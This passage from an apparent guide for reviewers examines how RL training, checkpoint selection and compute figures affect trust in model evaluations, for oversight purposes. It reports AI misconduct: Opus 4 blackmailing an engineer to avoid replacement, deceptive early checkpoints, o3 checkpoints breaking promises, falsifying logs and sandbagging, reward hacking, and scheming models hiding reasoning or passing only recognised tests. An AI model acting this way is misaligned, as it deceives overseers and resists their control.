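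Now suppose that 200 units of training are spread over ten tasks, and that reward-seeking carries over fully from one task to another while ordinary skills don't carry over at all. The ordinary approach gets only a tenth of the practice on each task, so it needs all 200 units to catch up. By then reward-seeking accounts for over 99% of attempts, compared with 2.7% if all 200 units had gone to one task.

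That result depends heavily on what carries over: if ordinary skills carried over as well as reward-seeking did, the extra tasks would make no difference in this example. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic, which has nothing to do with reward-seeking, probably generalises well too. Varied training may therefore favour general competence at least as much as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* warns against taking its details seriously and proposes experiments on small models to measure how well each kind of skill transfers. Apollo Research has tested its own framework on several models and RL set-ups.

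Evidence from actual training is mixed. Apollo and OpenAI developed a test for reward-seeking that uses checkpoints from different points in an RL run. Each checkpoint is taught, through invented documents, that its grader wants one thing and someone else, such as its users, wants another. In a version of OpenAI's o3, later checkpoints more often did what the grader wanted. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RL and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model family, and OpenAI's training differed from the Allen Institute's in many ways besides the variety of tasks. Outsiders could test Olmo 3 this way only because the Allen Institute had published the checkpoints, and they can't yet do the same for most commercial models.

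### The settings to ask for

Most of what a reviewer needs in order to avoid these mistakes is already in the developer's files.

| What to ask for | The error it exposes |
|---|---|
| The prompt layout and sampling settings behind the scores before and after RL | Counting recovery from a bad layout as a new ability |
| The training data, or a search of it for the test questions | Counting memory as reasoning |
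| The clipping limits, the number of updates per batch and the penalty for drifting | Assuming that every change in behaviour came from the reward |
| The scores from a matching run with random rewards | Crediting the grader with a gain that didn't need it |
| The number of seeds, every seed's score and which model the developer released | Mistaking a lucky run for a better recipe |
| The number of different RL tasks and the amount of training on each | Testing only for tricks specific to one task and missing a habit that spans many |

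The run with random rewards is the main item that a developer may not have, and it could take a lot of compute. A run on a smaller or older model would not be a safe substitute, because even two checkpoints of OLMo 2 responded differently to the same random rewards. The developer would have to start from the checkpoint it used for the real run, but it could stop the random-reward run much earlier and compare the two runs at that point.

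## When training stops and which checkpoint is released

Even a single training run produces many models, because the developer saves checkpoints along the way and can release any of them. The developer needs a rule for when to stop training and which checkpoint to keep. Olmo's last RL run ended because the team ran out of compute, a reason unrelated to the model's behavior. A developer can also keep adjusting a model until it passes the safety tests and then release it. This makes the pass harder to interpret, even though it sounds more responsible than stopping when compute runs out.

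### The criticism of Claude Opus 4's system card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. The *System Card* (2025) for the two models describes tests on multiple checkpoints, which Anthropic calls "snapshots". The tests included the company's first broad alignment assessment, in which it checked Opus 4 for deception, hidden goals, sabotage and similar problems.

The early checkpoints often played characters with undesirable goals, and early candidates for release would readily plan terrorist attacks when prompted. Anthropic intervened several times during training, once by restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out, and concluded that it had largely fixed the willingness to help with such requests.

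Anthropic had also hired Apollo Research to test an early checkpoint. The checkpoint engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and Apollo advised against deploying it even inside the company. Anthropic thought the main cause was the checkpoint's deference to harmful system prompts, a problem Anthropic had not yet fixed, and pointed out that Apollo had told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" in most of the tests. Anthropic believed the final model behaved roughly like other released models, based on similar tests of its own. But it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, which would have been the most direct check.

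nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, thought the card implied a stopping rule: keep testing and adjusting until enough of the tests pass, then release the result. Under that rule every released model passes, whatever it is really like. A model could pass because it recognises tests and behaves well only in them. It could also have learned to behave in the particular cases that the developer tests and nowhere else. nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Opus 4 was deceiving anyone, but very little of that confidence came from the card. A company that had wrongly cleared a deceptive model might have published much the same document.

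### What a pass is worth after several attempts

Some arithmetic shows how strong this objection is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of situations and is tested in 100 random situations. The probability that it behaves well in all of them, and so passes, is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. Now suppose the developer has ten candidates, and each misbehaves in its own random 2% of situations. The probability that all ten fail is 0.867¹⁰, or 24%, so there is a 76% chance that at least one passes. Any candidate that passes still misbehaves in 2% of situations.

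A reviewer who hears that a checkpoint passed also needs to know how many candidates failed. Suppose the reviewer initially thinks the developer's training is equally likely to produce a model that misbehaves in 2% of situations or one that misbehaves in 0.5%.

| What the reviewer learns | Chance that the rate is 2% |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| There was one candidate, and it passed | 18% |
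| There were ten candidates, and at least one passed | 43% |
| There were ten candidates, and exactly one passed | Over 99% |

The last two rows can describe the same event. If the rate were 0.5%, about six of the ten candidates should have passed, so nine failures are strong evidence for the higher rate. A developer that reports only the pass leaves the reviewer at 43% at best, and a reviewer who assumes there was only one candidate will be far too confident.

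These figures depend on the candidates being independent, which is roughly true of separate runs with different seeds but not of checkpoints from one run. Each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before, so neighbouring checkpoints will mostly misbehave in the same situations. Suppose all ten candidates misbehave in some of the same situations, and the rest of each candidate's 2% is specific to that candidate.

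| Situations in which all ten misbehave | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| 1% | 36% |
| 1.5% | 22% |
| 2% | 13% |

The chance of a lucky pass when choosing among neighbouring checkpoints is therefore much lower than 76%. But because of the overlap, ten neighbouring checkpoints that all pass are hardly more reassuring than one.

Anthropic also changed the training between tests, which can change a result more than picking a lucky checkpoint. Suppose a model fails two of the 100 test situations and the developer trains it on those two. If the model learns only those cases, it will pass the test and still misbehave in almost 2% of situations. If it learns something more general, its rate of misbehavior will fall. Only a test with new situations can distinguish these outcomes. A reviewer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% needs to see no failures in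 149 new situations.

nostalgebraist asked for tests of this kind, which the developer would keep out of the process and run only on the final checkpoint. The proposal has a difficulty, which nostalgebraist acknowledged. If the final checkpoint fails, the developer will presumably fix it and test again, and the held-out test will have started to guide the training. A developer can still limit the damage by using such tests rarely.

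Selection can also raise a model's score in public rankings. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a developer could test several private variants there and publish only the best. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, enough to win about 57% of comparisons with an otherwise equal model. If the variants' scores follow a bell curve, ten variants would give about 41 of those points. Some of the gain may be real, as with the best of ten seeds, but a reader who sees only the published score can't tell how much to subtract.

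When Anthropic tested for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, it guarded against selection by running the tests on multiple checkpoints and giving all the scores to the people deciding which safeguards the models needed. A low score from one checkpoint therefore couldn't hide a high score from another. For behaviour, judging a model by the worst result from any checkpoint would be cautious, but unfair to a developer that had really fixed the problem. Publishing the whole history is better, and Anthropic published part of it when it described how badly the early checkpoints had behaved.

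### What two co-authors of the assessment replied

Two people who had worked on the assessment publicly answered the criticism. One agreed that the description fitted some mundane behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, but not the rest. For most of the assessment, people or another AI system searched for inputs that would make the model misbehave, and changed their approach as they went instead of using a fixed set of questions. A model can't pass such a search by learning a list of cases. The co-author conceded that the problem remains, since a developer could keep adjusting the model until its best searchers found nothing, but thought Anthropic had not adjusted Opus 4 very hard against the assessment.

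Anthropic had also released the model with known failures rather than training until it passed every test. In one fictional scenario, Opus 4 learned that an engineer was about to replace it with another AI system and was having an affair. It tried blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the new system was said to share its values. The team made no targeted attempt to remove this behaviour because nobody understood its cause, and the team considered the only available fix, training on examples just like the test, too narrow.

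The same co-author first wrote that the team had also not tried to reduce the model's tendency to take drastic action on its own, such as reporting users to the police. The co-author later retracted this because there had been some mitigation, though it probably had little effect. Reviewers should ask for written records as well as interviews, because even someone who helped write the assessment can get the training history wrong.

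The other co-author said the actual rule was to keep training until the team was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was severe enough to delay the launch. The team kept track of which tests had heavily influenced training and gave more weight to the others. It did not deliberately save any test for the end. The co-author thought the separation between training and testing was good enough, though not strict.

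This co-author shared the worry that a deceptive model might have produced the same results, and didn't claim that the assessment was fully robust to it. But the team had tested early checkpoints and similar older models, and the co-author argued that a deceptive model would very probably have slipped up at some point. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on the model's history, so an outside reviewer who has only the final model can't check it.

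Both stressed that the assessment was not a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. One of them would have based a safety case for Opus 4 mainly on its limited abilities, and cited the same limits as the reason for believing that it wasn't faking good behaviour during training. Some readers found this worrying, since a company without a good procedure for weak models may struggle to find one for strong models in time. This objection is stronger now that newer models are better at keeping things out of their written reasoning.

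Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) later described more precisely how the tests had influenced the training of Opus 4. The results mostly affected broad decisions, such as how much harmlessness training to use. Anthropic had also made a few dozen RL prompts with the same tool it used for its automated audits. It argued that these prompts were too few to teach the model about the tests, and it saw no appreciable change even in the behaviours they targeted. It added dozens of new tests afterwards. Anthropic made no meaningful use of its tests of sabotage ability during training, so those come closest to the held-out tests nostalgebraist wanted.

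Publishers of test data often add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the files and exclude them from training. In one public test of sycophancy, the relevant files lacked the string, and Anthropic wasn't confident that it had excluded them, so the test may have leaked into the training data.

The best evidence in Anthropic's favour is that results from new and improved tests it ran after the release mostly matched the assessment. The most worrying discovery was that Opus 4 tended to affirm the delusions of simulated users in long conversations. The original assessment included a brief check for this, but the results were encouraging because Opus 4 usually pushed back early in a conversation. The assessment therefore missed the failure, which appears only in longer conversations.

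On balance, nostalgebraist was right that a pass means little under the rule the card seemed to imply, but Anthropic's process was less mechanical than that rule. A reviewer still can't tell how much the pass means, because Anthropic says only that it tested "multiple" checkpoints across training and has not published a list of what it changed after each failure.

### How the stopping point changes a model

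The stopping point also matters when nobody selects a checkpoint for its test results, because longer training can change a model in ways the usual tests don't reveal. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-1B, a small early Olmo model, and gave each the same kinds of post-training. Later checkpoints performed better before post-training, but after it, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one from 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions, and overall it was about as good as a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion.

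Springer and colleagues traced this to models' growing sensitivity to changes in their weights. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models and measured how much perplexity rose. The same noise did more damage to models that had been pre-trained for longer. Fine-tuning had the same effect, and higher learning rates did more damage. Early in pre-training, the model improves quickly and its sensitivity grows slowly, so more training helps. Later, improvement slows, and beyond some point the extra damage outweighs it. Larger changes to the weights make that point come earlier.

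The original OLMo-1B checkpoints can't prove this on their own, because the learning rate fell during the run, so each checkpoint had a different one. The controlled experiments removed this difference but used models with at most 90 million weights. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines the role of the learning rate.

It isn't clear how far this applies to large models. The effect didn't appear in the OLMo model with 7 billion weights, which was pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per weight. OLMo-1B had roughly 3,000 per weight at the end. Nobody has established that this ratio is what matters. If it is, Olmo 3 is in little danger at about 170 tokens per weight, while Meta's Llama 3 8B, at about 1,900, is much nearer to the range where OLMo-1B got worse. A reviewer who knows the number of tokens, the number of weights and the learning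 rate can at least see whether to worry. The risk matters most if customers will fine-tune the model, because tests of the unmodified model won't show how much it forgets when fine-tuned.

Longer RL can change what a model's good behaviour depends on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the test for reward-seeking that Apollo and OpenAI ran on checkpoints of o3, taken from a capability training run before any safety training. The researchers made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders reward finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, graders reward honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

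The documents need to describe the grader and leadership as having opposing preferences. In early experiments, the researchers gave models documents about only one authority's preferences, and the models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model might then do what the grader wants to please its users. When the grader and leadership have opposing preferences, the model has to choose between them.

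Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Graders reward finishing the task | Graders reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A reviewer who tested the late checkpoint while it believed that graders reward honesty would have found it much more honest than the early one. But the same checkpoint broke its promise nearly nine times in ten when it believed the opposite. An honesty score for such a model partly measures what the model believes the test rewards.

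The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 coding evaluations. Percentages are awkward here because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% can hardly move. They therefore used the difference in log-odds,

Δ = logit(*p*₁) − logit(*p*₂), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Here *p*₁ is how often the model uses a style when the grader wants it and the other authority wants the alternative, and *p*₂ is how often it uses the same style when their preferences are swapped. A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. (For the broken promises, Δ would be about 0.7 early in the run and 4.2 late.) On average, Δ rose over the run when the grader disagreed with the users or the developer. It changed much less when two authorities other than the grader disagreed, so RL had not simply made the model more suggestible.

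To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please one known authority. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right authority every time. It also found a much stronger preference for the grader in a version Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards, with an average shift of 86 points, compared with 33 in the ordinary model.

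The o3 result comes from one run, and the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The released o3 also went through safety training that these checkpoints had not. The researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the work, recommends looking for reward-seeking in checkpoints during training, not only after deployment.

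Another study of the same run shows that a reviewer who examines only the final model can miss behavior seen in earlier checkpoints. OpenAI counted how often o3 reasoned about grading or oversight that wasn't part of the test's scenario. This became more common during capability training, even in a test where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. In one test, where the model could falsify a log to avoid penalties, a late RL checkpoint reasoned this way in 54.9% of attempts and misbehaved in 95.2%. For the released o3, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%.

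Someone who tested only the released model would conclude that it almost never falsifies logs. That may be right, because the later training may have taught the model to behave well for good reasons. But the model may instead have learned to stop writing about graders while still trying to satisfy them. OpenAI could not yet tell which, but a reviewer who knew about the 95.2% would know to investigate. The later training also didn't help in a test of sandbagging, where reasoning about grading or oversight rose from 23.5% of attempts at the late checkpoint to 54.5% in the released model, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

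### Apollo Research's proposal to assess the whole run

In 2026 Apollo Research proposed that outside bodies examine how a developer carries out post-training, as well as the resulting model. It calls this a training-run assessment. The main aim is to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend and hides its intentions or abilities.

A scheming model could escape tests of the final checkpoint only if it were good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning didn't reveal the scheming. Apollo expects neither to be true early in training. A model that has only just learned to play along with its training will probably have to reason about it in writing. With practice it can stop writing this reasoning out, and developers often penalise long reasoning, which encourages this. Each time the developer catches the model misbehaving and trains against it,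 the model may also become more cautious about when to try again.

The developer's repairs could also hide the evidence. If staff see alarming reasoning, the easiest response is to train the model on examples of nicer reasoning. After enough rounds, this has much the same effect as letting a grader penalise the chain of thought. In its proposal, Apollo estimates a somewhat better than even chance that scheming, if it arises, would be detectable at some point in post-training and much harder to detect at the end.

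According to the proposal, a model's history doesn't matter for flaws that are easy to trigger. If an early checkpoint used slurs, testing the final model will show whether it still does. History helps with flaws that testers can't easily trigger. A secret loyalty to one customer, or an ability that works only after a password, might never show up in a test, but the examples that taught it would be in the training data.

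An assessment could include up to three kinds of work. The least intrusive is testing checkpoints. The reviewer either gets direct access to them or sends the developer a fixed set of tests to run. Direct access is more useful because the reviewer can follow up on odd results.

The reviewer could also inspect the training data, including the supervised fine-tuning examples, the RL tasks and graders, and records of the model's attempts. Tests on a checkpoint can show that it fakes good behaviour in an invented scenario, but only the records can show whether it did so during training and was rewarded for it. Apollo has the impression that developers' staff trace nearly every failure to a local fault, such as a broken grader. Under the proposal, outsiders would check this, because a failure encouraged by hundreds of tasks is harder to fix than one caused by a local fault.

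In a process review, the developer would hand over a log of each decision it made during the run, what it had observed, and what it changed in response. The argument over Opus 4 lacked such a log, which would list the restored dataset and the fixes that followed failed tests. If the log also listed every candidate and its results, a reviewer could judge how strong the evidence from the final pass was.

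Developers will worry about leaks, and Apollo distinguishes between two kinds of secret. Training data and raw chains of thought are valuable to a competitor only in bulk. A reviewer can work with them on the developer's own machines, which can limit how much information leaves. Other secrets, such as a change to the architecture or the source of the RL data, can be stated in a sentence or two. Limits on data transfers can't protect these once someone has read them, so the developer has to rely mostly on non-disclosure agreements.

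The most informative inspections would reveal secrets short enough to state in a sentence. To understand RL records, a reviewer would need to know the objective, the clipping limits, how many answers the model gives to each prompt and how the developer filters out bad attempts. Apollo suggests starting with an old run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. A reviewer could also send the developer instructions for an AI grader that searches the data, and receive only the scores. But writing good instructions would almost certainly require seeing some of the data. Process logs should be easier to share, since the developer can black out sensitive entries.

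Most of this work can be done during training, so it need not delay a release. This is an advantage over testing the final model, for which outside evaluators have sometimes had less than a week.

The proposal acknowledges several limits. Nobody has found a scheming model that arose in ordinary training, so nobody knows how to test for one properly, even with full access. Evaluators need access to training runs to learn how, but developers are reluctant to give access to evaluators who haven't learned yet. There is also no agreed measure of how much a developer can adjust a model in response to tests before the tests no longer show whether it is scheming. Scheming might stay hidden throughout training, and an assessment would then miss it. If tools for reading a model's internal activity become reliable enough to detect scheming directly, most of the reason for these assessments will disappear.

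Apollo also plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it stands to benefit from demand for them. Its better-than-even estimate therefore deserves some caution, although the o3 results support the weaker claim that earlier checkpoints can show things the released model doesn't.

Apollo thinks developers could begin right away by running an outside evaluator's fixed tests on their own checkpoints. The evaluator would need a complete list of the checkpoints and the results for all of them. Otherwise, a developer could make a run look safe by choosing which results to send back, just as it could by choosing a checkpoint that passes.

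## What a compute figure reveals: DeepSeek and Anthropic

Reviewers can see checkpoints and training logs only if the developer shares them. But they can sometimes estimate the training compute themselves from the model's size and the amount of training data, then check the estimate against the number of chips and how long they ran. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its models' weights, has published enough figures to show how this method works and where it fails.

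### What DeepSeek's figures include

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model from December 2024 and breaks down its training by stage in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. DeepSeek trained the model on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
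| Training on longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the last column isn't what DeepSeek paid. The total covers only the official run, not earlier research or the trial runs DeepSeek used to choose the architecture, algorithms and data.

DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3's base model into R1, which reasons in writing. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the extra cost at 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000. R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned without example answers, took 101,000 of those hours. Creating fine-tuning examples took 5,000, and R1 itself took 41,000. The breakdown has no entry for the reward models or for the preliminary experiments on a model with 30 billion weights. It also leaves out the base model, so the $294,000 figure omits about 95% of the cost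 of training R1, and more if experiments are counted.

### Estimating compute from size and data

During training, each weight takes part in about six operations per token. Two are the multiplication and addition that help produce the prediction, and about four more go into working out how the weight should change. This gives the usual estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

The word "active" matters because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for any one token, in this case 37 billion of 671 billion. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations, roughly three times as many as Olmo 3's main run.

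The GPU-hours provide a check on DeepSeek's compute figure. Pre-training took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, or 9.6 billion GPU-seconds, so each chip averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the H800's peak speed at 9.9 × 10¹⁴ in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.5 × 10¹⁵ in FP8, the less precise 8-bit format that V3 used for most of its calculations. The chips therefore ran at 35% of their 16-bit peak, or 23% of their FP8 peak. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pre-training, so DeepSeek's compute and GPU-hour figures are consistent.

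The same check catches the common mistake of using all 671 billion weights in the calculation. That would give 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have required each chip to run at four times its FP8 peak.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimated 2.5 million GPU-hours, about 10% below DeepSeek's reported total. Its cost estimate was about half of DeepSeek's because it assumed a lower price for computing. A reviewer should therefore ask for GPU-hours or operations rather than dollars.

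Agreement between the numbers doesn't prove that they are true. If DeepSeek had reported half as many tokens and half as many hours, the numbers would still agree. Anyone can count the active weights, since DeepSeek released them, but the token and hour counts are developer assurances. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's training numbers.

### What the estimate leaves out

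The formula is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, where the number of tokens depends on how many answers the model writes and how long they are. DeepSeek published enough to set a rough ceiling on the number of tokens for R1-Zero. Training lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of 5.3 million answers. Each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. If every answer had reached the limit, the model would have written 211 billion tokens.

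Each of those tokens takes about ten operations per active weight: two to generate it, two for a reference model that helps limit drift, and six for training. The total is therefore at most about 8 × 10²² operations, or just over 2% of pre-training. Redwood could not make this calculation for OpenAI's accidental grading because OpenAI had withheld the amount of RL.

Estimating compute from GPU-hours is much less precise, because much of an RL run is spent generating answers, which uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu give a utilisation of 5–20% for RL in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. Across the full range of 1–20%, R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours could represent anywhere from 4 × 10²¹ to 7 × 10²² operations.

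R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during RL, which took less than 4% as many GPU-hours as pre-training. An outsider who estimated only the pre-training compute would have had no reason to expect this improvement.

The figure also leaves out the compute used to generate training text with other models. V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, and its 5,000 GPU hours of post-training almost certainly don't include training that model. R1 was built on V3's base model, so how to divide the compute between them is partly an accounting choice. DeepSeek also found that some web pages in V3's pre-training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, which OpenAI had paid to generate, though DeepSeek says it did not add such answers deliberately. For judging reliability, knowing which models wrote the text matters more than counting the missing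 operations, because a model can learn bad habits from another model's text.

The largest omission is probably experiments and discarded runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024. Press reports, based on documents for investors, gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research, for a total of $5 billion. It estimated that the final runs behind models such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o cost about $500 million. Denain and Wu did the same analysis for two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

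| Developer | Spending on research and training compute | Share that went on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

These shares are rough. If OpenAI had spread its research compute over four years, the total would be $7 billion and the share about 7%. One video model, whose compute Denain and Wu had to guess, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending. The table also measures spending rather than operations. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computing than of the spending.

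If DeepSeek's spending followed a similar pattern, V3's $5.6 million would imply a total of roughly $25 million to $58 million. Nobody outside the company knows whether it did. A large budget for experiments gives a developer many chances to adjust its recipe to the benchmarks, and a reviewer can't determine from the final run's compute how many variants the developer tried.

### Estimating the compute of closed models

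OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't usually publish how many weights a model has or how many tokens it was trained on, so outsiders have to guess these inputs to the compute formula. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI thought it was easier to estimate the size of the cluster and how long it ran, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. It estimated that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the two low figures and the two high figures gives a range of 86 million to 396 million GPU-hours.

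Epoch AI assumed that the extra training for OpenAI's o-series reasoning models took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the base model. The estimate is therefore least reliable for the stage that most shapes a reasoning model's behaviour.

In December 2026, Anthropic published information that outsiders could check their estimates against. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's record of pre-training loss, the average prediction error that pre-training is meant to reduce. He also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that another Anthropic co-founder clarified that the 10²⁶ figure includes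 post-training.

In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates, revised his figure for the Claude Opus 4 series. He had based it partly on what the models would cost to run at a plausible profit margin.

| Assumption | Before the disclosure | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active weights | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active weight | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
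| Compute by the formula | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

Estimators often assume the data grows in proportion to the model. With *k* tokens for each of *N* active weights, the formula becomes 6 × *k* × *N*², so any error in model size is squared. Overestimating the size by 44% roughly doubles the compute estimate, and doubling *k* doubles it again, which accounts for the whole fourfold difference. Nesov also changed his guess about the number format from FP8 to 16-bit and lowered his assumed chip utilisation. He chose the new values to fit Anthropic's statement, so they don't independently confirm it.

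Readers also can't tell from the statement how much compute any particular Claude model used. "Most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models may be among them. The ceiling is about 30 times V3's compute, so a model under it could have used far less than the ceiling allows.

Individual training runs now cost little compared with what Anthropic spends on compute. On H100-class chips at 25% utilisation and $2 per hour, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $225 million. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That figure includes the cost of serving customers, but Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

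Anthropic has begun to publish some figures on how it divides its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as a public measure and says that embedded outside evaluators will monitor such figures. In one week of July 2026, safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute and research led by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic considers compute one of the easiest inputs to verify. But a reviewer can't tell from a company-wide share for one week how a particular model was trained.

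### What compute says about reliability

A compute figure can help a reviewer decide whether a jump in capability needs explaining. If a new model scores much higher than its predecessor and used ten times the compute, the improvement is roughly what one would expect. If it used the same amount, the gain came from something else, such as better algorithms, more RL, training on text from a stronger model, or test questions in the training data. Each calls for a different check. A reviewer would look for reward hacking after heavy RL, and would test the model on new questions if it seemed likely that the original ones had leaked into the training data.

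Total compute can mislead a reviewer about a model's ability, though. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less compute because OpenAI had put more into post-training. In its example, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new reasoning methods to get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The total falls by about 90%, while post-training's share rises from 1% to 9%. A reviewer who saw only the total would expect a weaker model and would not know that post-training now accounted for much more of its ability.

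Kaplan's data on pre-training loss illustrate a similar point. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives these figures alongside scores on an index that Anthropic compiles from many capability tests.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
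| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so their losses can't be compared. Within each company, models with almost the same loss have scores that differ by ten points or more. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

A reviewer who knew the RL compute could tell roughly how strongly post-training had shaped the model's behaviour, but not which behaviour it had encouraged. R1's second RL stage had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used reward models of human preferences only in the last 400. It had found that training on these rewards for longer could lead to reward hacking. In one experiment, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. Using the preference rewards for all 1,700 steps might have taken about the same number of GPU-hours and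 produced a less reliable model. A reviewer therefore needs to know how much RL the developer did with each kind of reward, as well as the total.

Kaplan worries that a limit on pre-training alone would encourage developers to apply very heavy RL to smaller base models. Anthropic uses thousands of RL tasks, and heavy training can amplify a flaw in any of them. As evidence, he cites misalignment scores, where lower is better, from automated audits of four models that were post-trained in the same period. The score fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest.

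This is weak evidence about RL because the comparison varies the base model, not the amount of RL. Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the audit. He also expects that developers under such a limit might move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. The split between pre-training and post-training compute would then mean much less, even if reported accurately.

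### How better algorithms weaken the link

A compute figure also means little without a date, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate held for the two years after V3's release, V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations would now train a model as capable as one that needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ in December 2024. At that rate, an error as large as Nesov's equals about nine months of progress.

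Developers can differ almost as much at a single point in time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many GPU-hours as V3 (30.84 million), on better chips, and performed about as well or worse. Kaplan thinks that most recent gains have come from algorithmic progress, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run. Laws that use this number as a threshold might then fail to cover that developer.

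Researchers still need compute to test ideas for better algorithms. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, so doubling research compute alone would speed up progress by 37%. If this is even roughly right, a reviewer who wants to know how quickly a developer's next models will improve should ask how much compute it uses for experiments, which the figure for a final training run leaves out.

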